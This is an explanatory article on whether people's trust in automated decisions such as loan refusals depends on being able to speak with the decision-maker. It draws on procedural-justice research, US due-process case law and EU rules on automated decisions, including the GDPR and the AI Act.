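# Whether people's trust in automated decisions depends on being able to talk with the decision-maker

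## What trust and dialogue mean in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or mainly by itself. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, platforms to close accounts, and public bodies to check benefit claims. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, often cannot talk to whoever or whatever made it. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science have studied whether this makes people trust the decision-maker less, and whether reasons, accuracy or human oversight (a person who checks the software and can correct it) make up for the missing conversation.

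Dialogue means any two-way exchange with the decision-maker or its representative, such as a hearing, questions that get answers, or a challenge that gets a reply. Voice is the part of dialogue that gives the person a chance to present views or evidence to the decision-maker.

### A loan refusal

A woman applies online for a $71,000 loan on a city property. She earns $3,069 a month, has a good credit history and no co-applicant, and wants to repay over 480 months. A scoring system (software that uses such facts to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay) refuses her, and she learns this from an electronic message. The figures come from a case that Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl wrote for *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), in which the applicant is a man. She could speak or get an answer at four points.

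Before the decision, she can communicate with the lender only through the application form. It has fields for income and loan term, but nowhere to say that her pay goes up next month. Filling it in gives the lender data but hardly gives her voice, since the lender chose every question. A lender that wanted to hear her could add space for an open statement or offer a call with a loan officer.

When the lender announces its decision, it can treat the matter as final or invite a response. At a minimum, it can tell the applicant that software made the decision. It can also name a person who will answer questions and give a deadline for objecting.

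When she asks why, the lender can list the factors that counted, rank them, or tell her what would have changed the result. Here, any one of three changes would have been enough: a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, a term of 408 months or less, or a property in the countryside. The lender can give all of this as one-way text. It becomes dialogue once she can ask a question in return, such as why a shorter term helps when it raises her monthly payment. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) goes further and proposes a right for affected people to rerun the decision on changed inputs and see whether the result changes. The applicant would then choose what to examine, rather than the organisation choosing what to explain.

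When she challenges the refusal, she claims that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes this from recourse, in which a person changes something about herself to qualify. The three changes above help with recourse, but they do little for an applicant who maintains that she would have repaid the loan on the terms she requested. She needs contestability, which means being able to challenge the decision and have the lender reconsider it.

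### Three claims in one question

The claim that trust depends on being able to talk with the decision-maker can mean that dialogue is necessary for trust, that it raises trust, or that nothing else can replace it. People who argue about the claim often switch between these meanings. Dialogue could raise an applicant's trust considerably without being necessary, if clear written reasons would have raised it just as much.

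The claim that dialogue is necessary for trust is the boldest and the easiest to refute. One well-documented group of people who trust a decision-maker that never lets them speak would be enough to disprove it, provided that they really trust the decision-maker rather than merely tolerate it. The claim is harder to support, because every plausible alternative to dialogue would have to fail to produce trust across many kinds of decision. A narrower claim, that dialogue is necessary when the stakes are high or the answer is no, is more likely to hold.

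Some recent theory leans towards treating dialogue as necessary. Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, describe a proposed shift from systems that explain themselves to a relationship of dialogue with the people affected. That is partly a moral claim about what organisations owe people, and it could be right even if people trusted systems that offered no dialogue. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven decision subjects, and the one who had applied for a loan wanted to negotiate with the system and point things out to it. But a wish for dialogue is weak evidence about trust, and the researchers recruited some participants from among their friends and colleagues.

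To show that dialogue raises trust, researchers need to randomly assign people to two groups that get the same decision with the same reasons, and let only one group discuss it with the decision-maker. Finding no difference in a large sample would count against the claim, as would finding that dialogue raised trust only when the decision was favorable. Field studies rarely isolate the exchange this well. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees of a small plastics manufacturer that had begun to require supervisor and employee to meet and reconcile their separate ratings of the employee's work. Trust in top management rose from 2.87 to 3.24 on a five-point scale among employees who had gone through the new appraisal, and from 2.94 to 2.97 among those who had not yet done so. But the new appraisal also brought clearer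 criteria and better feedback, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the conversation.

Testing whether giving reasons can replace dialogue requires four groups: one with neither, one with dialogue alone, one with reasons alone, and one with both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust averages 2.5 with neither, 3.5 with dialogue alone and 3.5 with reasons alone. If trust is also about 3.5 with both, either can replace the other, and a lender can choose the cheaper. If it is 4.5 with both, reasons raise trust as much as dialogue does but don't replace it, because dialogue still adds trust when people have been given reasons. A study that shows only that reasons raise trust can't distinguish between these two cases.

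The case of the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, suggests that impartiality may not be enough to earn trust when customers cannot see it. After customers complained that the card's credit decisions disadvantaged women, the New York Department of Financial Services (2021) investigated and found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or discriminatory effects, but it did find deficient customer service and transparency. These problems had undermined consumers' trust that credit decisions were fair, according to Banking Dive's account of the findings, and the companies dropped a rule that had made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms. The case is consistent with the view that people need answers, but it does not show whether they needed a conversation or only a better letter explaining the decision.

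### Trust and its neighbours

A 2021 review of 83 empirical papers on AI-assisted decisions, cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that definitions of trust were often incomplete or missing. One widely used definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses a version closer to the applicant's position, defining trust as willingness to be subjected to a decision-maker.

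A right to challenge a refusal is a form of control. An applicant who has this right stands to lose less, and may apply for that reason without trusting the lender any more than before. Mayer and colleagues note more generally that sanctions, or a lack of alternatives, can produce cooperation without trust. If applications rise after a lender introduces appeals, the lender cannot tell from application numbers alone whether it has raised trust or reduced the need for it.

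Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments for *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust. In those experiments, reliance means accepting an AI's advice, as the loan officer might. The applicant receives no advice, but she relies on the lender when, for example, she applies nowhere else.

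Compliance means doing what a decision demands, such as repaying a benefit, and fear of a penalty is enough to produce it. A decision-maker has legitimacy when people regard it as entitled to decide and feel they ought to accept its decisions, even unwelcome ones. Trust and perceived fairness both contribute to legitimacy, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). But the applicant could accept that a bank is entitled to choose its borrowers and still distrust its score. Perceived fairness is her judgement of how the lender treated her, while trust concerns what she is willing to risk with the lender.

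None of these guarantees that trust is warranted, meaning that it matches how reliable and fair the decision-maker actually is. A courteous hearing could raise trust in a scoring system that is wrong half the time.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, the qualities in the other party that lead people to trust it: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain, such as predicting who will repay a loan. Benevolence is wanting to do the person good, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable, so an applicant who rejects a lender's rule will see the lender as lacking integrity, however consistently it applies the rule. The scoring system in the loan case used gender as its least important factor, and most participants who read about the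 system thought gender was the least appropriate factor on the list.

This account fits software imperfectly because it assumes an identifiable party that people see as having a will of its own, and a scoring system has none. If the applicant perceives benevolence at all, she probably perceives it in the lender or its staff. Similarly, in interviews by Vereschak and colleagues, both practitioners and decision subjects tied trust in a system to trust in the people and organisations behind it. Researchers therefore need to specify whom or what people trust, since a pleasant loan officer may raise trust in the bank without changing trust in the score.

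Mayer and colleagues' account also suggests that dialogue might affect trust by helping people judge the decision-maker's benevolence. They propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other. An applicant who deals with the lender once, through a form, learns almost nothing about its benevolence, and a conversation is one of the few ways she could.

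### Four kinds of fairness

Most experiments on automated decisions measure perceived fairness, sometimes alongside trust and sometimes in its place. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice* (2012), traces how researchers came to divide it into four kinds:

- Fairness of the outcome, or distributive justice, is whether the result follows the right standard for sharing things out. The usual standard in organisations is equity, reward in proportion to contribution, though equality or need can be right elsewhere. The applicant might ask whether people with her record got loans.
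- Procedural fairness concerns the way the lender reached the decision. One tradition, from studies of legal disputes, stresses the chance to voice concerns and so influence the result. Another lists rules: a fair procedure is consistent, unbiased, accurate, ethical and open to correction.
- Informational fairness is whether the explanation was truthful and adequate.
- Fairness of personal treatment, or interpersonal justice, is whether the people who dealt with her were respectful and proper.

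A hearing relates mainly to procedural fairness, an answer to "why?" relates mainly to informational fairness, and the tone of either relates mainly to personal treatment. Appeals are hard to study because a successful one also changes the outcome, so researchers have to separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of winning. However, Colquitt cites hundreds of studies in which perceived fairness was distinct from outcome favourability (whether the decision went the way the person wanted).

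Ratings of the four kinds are correlated. On the scales that Colquitt developed, ratings of procedure and information typically correlate in the 0.60s, where 1 would be a perfect match, and ratings of outcome and procedure in the 0.50s. Voice may also need its own score, because an average across all the procedural items could hide a change in it. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, tested the same scales in a public-sector setting and found signs of a separate voice factor.

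### How researchers ask about trust and fairness

The table shows typical questions side by side. The questions about the loan come from Schoeffer and colleagues, the single ratings come from *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, and the questions about managers come from Mayer and Davis.

| Subject of the questions | Trust | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
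| A loan refusal | "I think I can trust the automated decision system." | Procedure: "Those procedures are free of bias." Information: whether the system explains its procedures thoroughly |
| An algorithm | One rating, from 0 (no trust at all) to 6 (extreme trust) | One rating, from 0 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair) |
| A company's managers | Willingness to give top management complete control over one's future there | "Top management tries hard to be fair in dealings with others." |

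Only the trust question about managers comes close to measuring vulnerability. Respondents to the loan question had to decide for themselves what trusting a scoring system would involve. The fairness question about managers is part of the integrity scale, so some of the link between fairness and trustworthiness comes from how trustworthiness was measured.

People who rate a decision as fairer also tend to trust it more. Among the 58 people in the pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues, trust correlated at 0.78 with procedural fairness and at 0.72 with informational fairness. Perceived fairness may produce trust, or people may form one overall impression and report it in all their answers. Because a correlation cannot distinguish these explanations, a rise in fairness ratings is a reason to expect a rise in trust but not a substitute for measuring it. None of the pilot's questions about procedural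 fairness covered whether applicants could state their case, so they could have captured any benefit of doing so only indirectly.

That pilot is a vignette experiment, the most common design in this field. Participants rate a described case that they did not live through, and the researchers vary its details at random. Everyone in the pilot read about loan refusals. One group saw only a list of the factors, and its average trust was 2.92 on a five-point scale. A second group saw the factors ranked and averaged 3.39. A third saw the ranked factors plus the three changes that would have led to approval, and averaged 3.83. Because participants were assigned to the versions at random, the differences in explanation probably caused the differences in trust, but the size of the effect is very uncertain with only about twenty people in each group.

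The same design could vary whether the applicant got a hearing, at little cost and without refusing anyone a real loan. But its participants have nothing at stake. Fewer than a third of those in the pilot had ever applied for a loan, and none lost one by taking part. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, they were reporting only how trustworthy the system looked, and such ratings can differ from what people do when the decision affects them.

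## Why being heard raises trust in human decision-makers

Most evidence about being heard comes from studies of human decision-makers, such as judges, supervisors and police officers. Some of these studies followed people whose own pay or penalty was being decided. Social psychologists began this work in the 1970s, and researchers on automated decisions later borrowed its theories and many of its questions.

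### Control over the evidence

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on which kind of trial people find fair. In an adversary trial, each side has a lawyer who presents its evidence. In the inquisitorial trials they devised for comparison, the judge or a court investigator gathers the evidence. They published the experiments as *Procedural Justice* in 1975, and Diamond and Zeisel reviewed them one by one in 1977.

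In one experiment, participants stood trial for business espionage in a made-up case. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and the rest did not know. Each trial followed one of the two procedures and ended in a verdict of guilty or not guilty, so the researchers could compare people who received the same verdict under different procedures. Participants and observers both rated the adversary trial fairer and were more satisfied with it. Disputants in this early work also trusted the judge more when they had more control over how the evidence was presented.

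Thibaut and Walker then looked at which features made the adversary trial attractive. Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer sided with the client, and when the client could choose the lawyer. Each feature raised satisfaction by about the same amount. Observers responded only to having a second lawyer. If that difference is general, vignette experiments may underestimate the value of a hearing, because their participants are also observers.

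Such results led to the idea of process control, which is a disputant's control over how they present their case, including having enough time to present it. Decision control is influence over the ruling itself. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, pooled 183 studies of fairness and traced the idea to these experiments, which suggested that disputants would give up decision control as long as they kept process control. In a later experiment with 119 undergraduates, more process control made a procedure seem fairer whether or not the ruling was binding.

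Decision-makers may not notice how much being heard matters to the people affected. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues report in *Procedure* (1976) that, in their group's earlier experiments, third parties such as judges cared more than disputants about controlling the decision and less about who controlled the evidence. A bank that designs its own appeals process is in the judge's position, so it may overlook how much customers value being heard.

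The experiments support a narrower conclusion than Thibaut and Walker's claim that the Anglo-American trial is superior to the European one. Diamond and Zeisel objected that the inquisitorial trials in the experiments were close to parody, since real European courts also have lawyers on both sides, and that students may not react as other citizens would. Neither objection seriously weakens the finding about control over evidence, although the second makes the size of the effect outside the laboratory uncertain.

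### Voice as one rule among several

The voice effect is the finding that people judge a procedure fairer when they have had a chance to give their views, even if they had no control over the result. Colquitt and colleagues count it among the most replicated findings in research on fairness. The psychologist Robert Folger used the term "voice" in a 1977 paper on how people experience inequity, and it has since replaced "process control" in much of the literature.

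Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, thought voice alone was too narrow a basis for fairness. In 1980 he proposed six rules for a fair procedure, only one of which is about voice. It requires the procedure to take account of the opinions of the groups affected. The other five require it to be consistent, unbiased, accurate, ethical and open to correction.

The pooled data partly support him. Process control by itself accounted for 26% of the variation in how fair people judged a procedure to be. Once Colquitt and colleagues took account of the fairness of the outcome, Leventhal's rules, personal treatment and explanations, its separate contribution almost disappeared, with a standardised coefficient of 0.03, against 0.30 for Leventhal's rules. Voice may still be important, because measures of Leventhal's rules can already include it. But the result suggests that a decision-maker who listens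 politely and then applies the rules inconsistently will gain little from listening.

### Voice that cannot change the result

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value voice only because it gives them a chance to change the decision. They had 179 undergraduates work towards a goal that someone else set. One group gave its views before the goal was set. Another gave its views after learning the goal, too late to affect it. A third group had no say. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

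Students who spoke before the goal was set gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke too late to change it, then those who had no say. Relevant information also raised fairness ratings. The study measured perceived fairness, so it doesn't show whether the students trusted the person who set the goal.

The researchers also asked how much control the students felt they had. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.26 with voice before the decision, 2.52 with voice after it and 1.68 with none. Speaking too late to affect the decision therefore produced more than half the gain in felt control that speaking beforehand did. This makes the result for late voice harder to interpret, because some of those students may have rated the procedure as fairer in the mistaken belief that they had some influence.

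However, statistical analysis showed that felt control explained only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness. People seem to value speaking for its own sake as well as for what it might achieve. After the decision, any influence they have is imagined, which would explain why speaking then raised perceived fairness less than speaking beforehand.

A field experiment suggests that being heard after a decision can also matter when people have more at stake than a laboratory task. *More Money, More Problems?* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2017) studied an Indian garment firm where more workers quit after a scheduled pay rise, especially those whose expectations had been furthest from the rise they got. Just after the rise, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of workers a survey about job conditions, their supervisor and their satisfaction. This removed almost all of the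 extra quitting, although the new wage was already settled. Workers may have stayed because they felt heard or because they hoped their answers would improve something other than the wage, so the result doesn't rule out a desire for influence. It also concerns quitting, which is not the same as trust.

### Influence, standing and uncertainty

There are three main explanations of the voice effect, and they make different predictions about when a hearing will help.

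The first explanation is that people want voice because it may get them a better result, either this time or in the long run. This fits the gap between early and late voice. It also fits two experiments in *Procedural justice in authority relations* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2007), in which voice had less effect on people's judgements of a procedure when their outcomes depended heavily on the authority. The paper's explanation is that people in this position suspect the authority may not consider their views. If so, a hearing may do least for people who depend most on the authority, such as someone whose whole income comes from one benefits office.

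The group-value theory of Allan Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler holds that people care whether the groups they belong to respect them. When an authority listens to them, they take it as a sign of that respect. In *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tyler concluded that people see procedures as fair when the procedures help them feel included. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) similarly describe fair procedures as ones that reassure people that the group will not exclude them or treat them as second-class members.

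This would explain why late voice works at all. It also fits Avery's (2000) *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted fairness ratings but actually speaking did not. An organisation may therefore benefit from offering a hearing even if few people take it up.

The theory also implies that voice should matter less when the authority belongs to a group the person does not identify with. *Reactions to outgroup authorities' decisions* (Ståhl et al., 2008) cites several studies in which procedural fairness had only a modest effect in such cases. A woman who applies once to an unfamiliar bank has less reason to care about her standing there than an employee has at work. Software has no group that people could belong to, so being heard before a machine decides would affect their sense of standing only if they thought the organisation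 behind it was listening.

The third explanation is fairness heuristic theory, which Kees van den Bos, Lind and Henk Wilke developed. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001) set out its steps in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*. Anyone who accepts an authority's power risks exploitation or rejection, and so wants to know whether the authority deserves trust. People rarely have enough information to tell, so they judge by what they can see, such as whether the authority let them speak. They form this judgement quickly, give extra weight to what they learn first, and interpret later events in light of it. If a lender refuses a loan without any discussion, the applicant may therefore have already formed a firm impression by the time the lender offers a good hearing a month later.

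If people rely on fairness because they don't know whether an authority can be trusted, voice should matter less to those with another basis for trust, such as a borrower who can judge a bank on twenty years of dealings. Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind tested this prediction in 1998. According to *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects*, voice affected perceived fairness most when people did not know whether the authority was trustworthy. It had less effect when they knew either way.

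A 2007 study by David De Cremer and Tyler is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding, which concerned fairness ratings. They found that voice increased cooperation with an authority more when people already trusted it, presumably because people who distrust an authority expect it to dismiss what they say. The two findings are compatible if voice has the largest effect when people don't know the authority, a smaller effect when they trust it and the smallest when they distrust it, but this ordering is a conjecture.

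Fairness rules other than being heard may work better where trust is low. In tax research, an experiment with 60 psychology students and a field study showed that a fair tax office increased voluntary compliance mainly among people with low trust in authorities. The theory behind that research stressed accuracy, consistency and lack of bias, which people can observe without believing that anyone is listening. An organisation that the public distrusts may therefore do better to show that it is impartial before it invites people to speak.

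### From fairness to trust in a supervisor

*Trust and fairness* (Lind, 2017) cites many studies by Tyler and others in which perceived fairness and trust in authorities were closely linked, in politics, in organisations and in the laboratory. Colquitt and colleagues found the same pattern in pooled data, where trust correlated at 0.56 with perceived procedural fairness and at 0.40 with process control. The correlation with process control comes from seven studies with about a thousand people, and corresponds to roughly a sixth of the variation in trust.

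In *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, Folger and Konovsky (1989) surveyed 217 employees of an American manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise. They asked how the supervisor had handled the decision, how fair the employees thought the size of the rise was, and how much they trusted the supervisor.

Employees' ratings of how the supervisor had handled the decision explained an extra 25% of the variation in trust after the researchers accounted for how fair employees thought the amount was. When the researchers accounted for the handling first, the perceived fairness of the amount explained only an extra 0.5%. Satisfaction with the pay rise, however, depended more on the amount than on the procedure. An employee could therefore be unhappy with her pay and still trust the person who set it.

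Two parts of the procedure were separately linked to trust. Feedback, which had the stronger link, covered whether the supervisor had let employees express their side and considered their views. Recourse, which had the weaker link, covered whether employees could find out the reasons for the size of their rise, discuss the evaluation or appeal. But the feedback scale also included questions about whether the supervisor had been honest, ethical and candid. Answering yes to those is close to saying that you trust the supervisor, so the scale probably exaggerates how much listening contributes to trust.

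Korsgaard and Roberson came closer to isolating voice in *Procedural Justice in Performance Evaluation* (1995), a survey of employees about their appraisal discussions. They separated employees' belief that their input could influence the appraisal from the chance to express their views regardless of influence. Both were associated with satisfaction with the appraisal, but only the chance to express views was independently associated with trust in the manager. This fits group-value theory better than the idea that people only want results.

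Both studies are one-time surveys, so trust could be causing the fairness ratings rather than resulting from fair treatment. People who generally trust others rate a procedure as fairer even when everyone has received the same information about it. Experiments help to show which causes which. In *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (1995), Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza varied how much consideration team leaders showed for members' input, and members trusted the leader more when the leader visibly considered it. *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* reports a laboratory experiment and a field study in which unfair procedures reduced trust, particularly when the authority had a lot of power over people.

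That last result complicates the finding that voice has less effect on people who depend heavily on an authority. Dependence may make people sceptical of an invitation to speak but also more sensitive to unfair treatment. If so, a powerful organisation can lose more trust through an unfair procedure than it can gain by adding a hearing to it.

### Courts and police

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly saw those authorities as more legitimate, and the repeated interviews gave some evidence that the fair treatment came before the belief in legitimacy. In a related 1989 study, he found that people were more likely to judge an authority fair if they believed that it was neutral, that its intentions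 could be trusted, and that it respected their standing.

In Tyler's model, one of the beliefs that makes a procedure seem fair is that the officer has good intentions, which is itself a form of trust. People may infer those intentions from the way the officer listens, and call the procedure fair for that reason. Trust can therefore lead to a judgment of fairness as well as follow from it, which is another reason to prefer randomised trials to correlations.

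Police forces have run several such trials. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a script. Officers using the script explained that they had chosen drivers at random, asked for the drivers' views on local policing, and treated them with respect. *Promoting Trust in Police* (Murphy, Mazerolle and Bennett, 2014) found that drivers who had heard the script reported more trust in the police. But only around 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. The script also combined asking for drivers' views with giving reasons and being courteous, so the trial can't show which of them mattered.

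MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy during Road Traffic Encounters*, found that a Scottish version of the trial did not raise general trust in the police, and that drivers' opinions of the officers who stopped them worsened compared with units that had carried on as usual. The researchers later attributed this partly to how managers had introduced the scheme to officers, many of whom felt that their own organisation treated them unfairly. Officers who resent a listening script may deliver it in a way that drivers notice.

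In a trial of traffic stops in Adana, Turkey, Sahin and colleagues (2017) found that a more respectful and informative stop improved drivers' views of that encounter but not of traffic police in general. An organisation checking whether its hearings work should therefore ask people how much they trust the organisation, as well as the staff member who conducted the hearing.

### When people see that nobody listened

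Being heard can also make people judge a decision more harshly. Folger and three colleagues called this the frustration effect in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979). In their experiment, having a say made people less content with an unfair payment when they learned that a peer also thought it unfair. Someone who has explained the problem, and knows that others see it too, is more likely to conclude that the decision-maker heard the argument and did not care, whereas someone who had no say can blame a poor result on the decision-maker's ignorance.

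Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students gave higher fairness ratings even when they spoke after the decision, so voice without influence is not enough to produce frustration. Frustration seems to depend on whether people can see that the decision-maker disregarded them. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* describes two laboratory experiments in which people who spoke after a decision had more negative emotions and were more willing to withdraw than people who spoke before it, but only under a confident leader. Perhaps a leader who seems certain looks unlikely to reconsider. The experiments compared late voice with earlier voice rather than with silence, so people who spoke late may still have felt better than if nobody had asked them.

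In five studies, Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found that employees who trusted management reacted particularly badly when a decision was both unfavourable and unfairly made, while those with little trust reacted particularly well when it was both favourable and fair. A sham hearing can therefore do more damage to an organisation that people trust than to one they don't.

People who are frustrated may change their behaviour before they complain. Among 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare institution, those with more opportunity to speak generally spoke up more, but the link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their input. A fall in the use of hearings can therefore be a sign that people feel ignored, although it can also mean that they are content. To tell which, an organisation could ask those who did speak whether they think anyone considered their points, and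 check how often a hearing has changed a decision.

The frustration effect gives people some protection against empty hearings, but only when they can recognize them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. A manager who hides his indifference well may gain as much trust as one who listens, and the employee then has less reason to challenge a wrong decision.

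## What the law requires, and two schemes in which people went unheard

Courts gave people hearings long before psychologists measured how hearings affect trust. Lawyers defend the practice on the grounds that it catches mistakes and that people should be able to argue their own case even if doing so doesn't change the decision.

### Why the law gives people a hearing

The US Supreme Court relied mostly on the first ground in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City officials had stopped, or were about to stop, some residents' welfare payments. Recipients could object in writing beforehand and get a full hearing afterwards. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a family that wrongly loses its welfare has nothing to live on while it waits.

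The Court also found written objections inadequate. Many recipients could not write well enough to make their case, and a letter does not let anyone adapt an argument to what the official seems to think important. The Court therefore required that recipients be able to speak to the person deciding, question the witnesses against them and get reasons for the decision. The web form in the loan case has the same weakness as a letter, since the applicant can't find out what the lender doubts and respond to it.

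Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits without holding a hearing first. It told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost. Under this test, a hearing is justified only if it prevents enough mistakes, so a sufficiently accurate scoring system could make it unnecessary.

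The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that ways of settling matters differ in how the people affected take part. Voters take part in an election by voting, and the parties to a contract take part by negotiating. In adjudication, the affected party presents "proofs and reasoned arguments" for a decision in her favour. Fuller considered this participation the essence of adjudication, so a judge who decided without it would not be adjudicating, even if the decisions were always correct.

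On Fuller's account, an argument only counts if the decision-maker can respond to it, so a chance to speak is not enough. If an applicant wrote a persuasive statement about her pay rise, a scoring system with no variable for pay rises would still produce the same score. However, Fuller was writing mainly about courts. A bank choosing its borrowers is more like a party negotiating a contract, although the applicant in the loan case could not negotiate or argue.

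Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, based the right to a hearing on respect. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), he argued that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has her own view of how the rule fits her situation. An official who ignores that view treats her as an object to manage. If Waldron is right, a correct decision can still wrong someone who was not heard.

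In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron asked what happens to these protections when governments automate. She described how programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into a Colorado benefits system. Nobody had adopted those rules openly, so the public had no chance to object to them. Recipients often could not learn why the system had cut their benefits, and officials at hearings tended to assume that the computer was right. Citron proposed that systems record the rules behind each decision and that hearing officers explain in detail why they rely on a computer's result.

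She also criticised the weighing in *Mathews* for counting only the benefit to the person at the hearing. If an expert witness exposes a fault in the software, everyone whose case the software decides may benefit, so an expensive hearing can be worth more than it seems.

Fuller, Waldron and Citron wrote about what decision-makers owe people, so their arguments do not show what makes people trust a decision-maker. Waldron links a hearing to respect, as group-value theory does, but only the theory predicts how people react.

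### What a refused loan applicant can demand

The constitutional rule in *Goldberg* binds American governments, not private lenders. If the applicant lives in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal but gives her no right to discuss them.

In the European Union she has more rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the applicant has explicitly consented. In either case, Article 22(3) gives her the right to have a person at the lender intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The lender normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request. The regulation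 does not require the lender to hear her before it decides, or specify what the person who intervenes must look at. It also does not guarantee that the intervention will change anything.

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. This could have left applicants with nobody to question, because the bank did not calculate the score and the agency did not refuse the loan. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had told a woman who was refused a loan her score and, in general terms, how it was calculated, but it withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the applicant can use her Article 22 rights against the agency.

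A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

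The Court required an explanation because people need one to express their views and contest the decision effectively. The law therefore treats reasons as preparation for a challenge, whereas Schoeffer and colleagues, in their pilot study of loan refusals, tested whether reasons by themselves create trust. A list of changes that would have led to approval might meet much of the Court's requirement, but it is little help with a challenge.

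Article 22 covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so it does not apply if a loan officer really considers the case and the score is only one factor. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*). People who believe that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 86 does not give applicants a right to reply.

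### Two EU reforms and the position in December 2026

The EU has been amending both laws through packages it calls digital omnibuses. The AI package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It postpones the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, which are in the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The package did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date that FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives.

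An applicant may still find Article 86 hard to use. The article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the delayed part of the Act, so a lender could argue that no scoring system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amended transitional rules, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempt high-risk systems that were already in use before the delayed duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86 too, so a lender could keep an old scoring system outside it for years. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. Until a court settles these points, the applicant has a stronger claim to reasons under the GDPR.

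The European Commission's data package, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself, but as of December 2026 it is not law and Article 22 is unchanged. The proposal would reword Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. It would keep the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not adopted one. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament's position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a final text.

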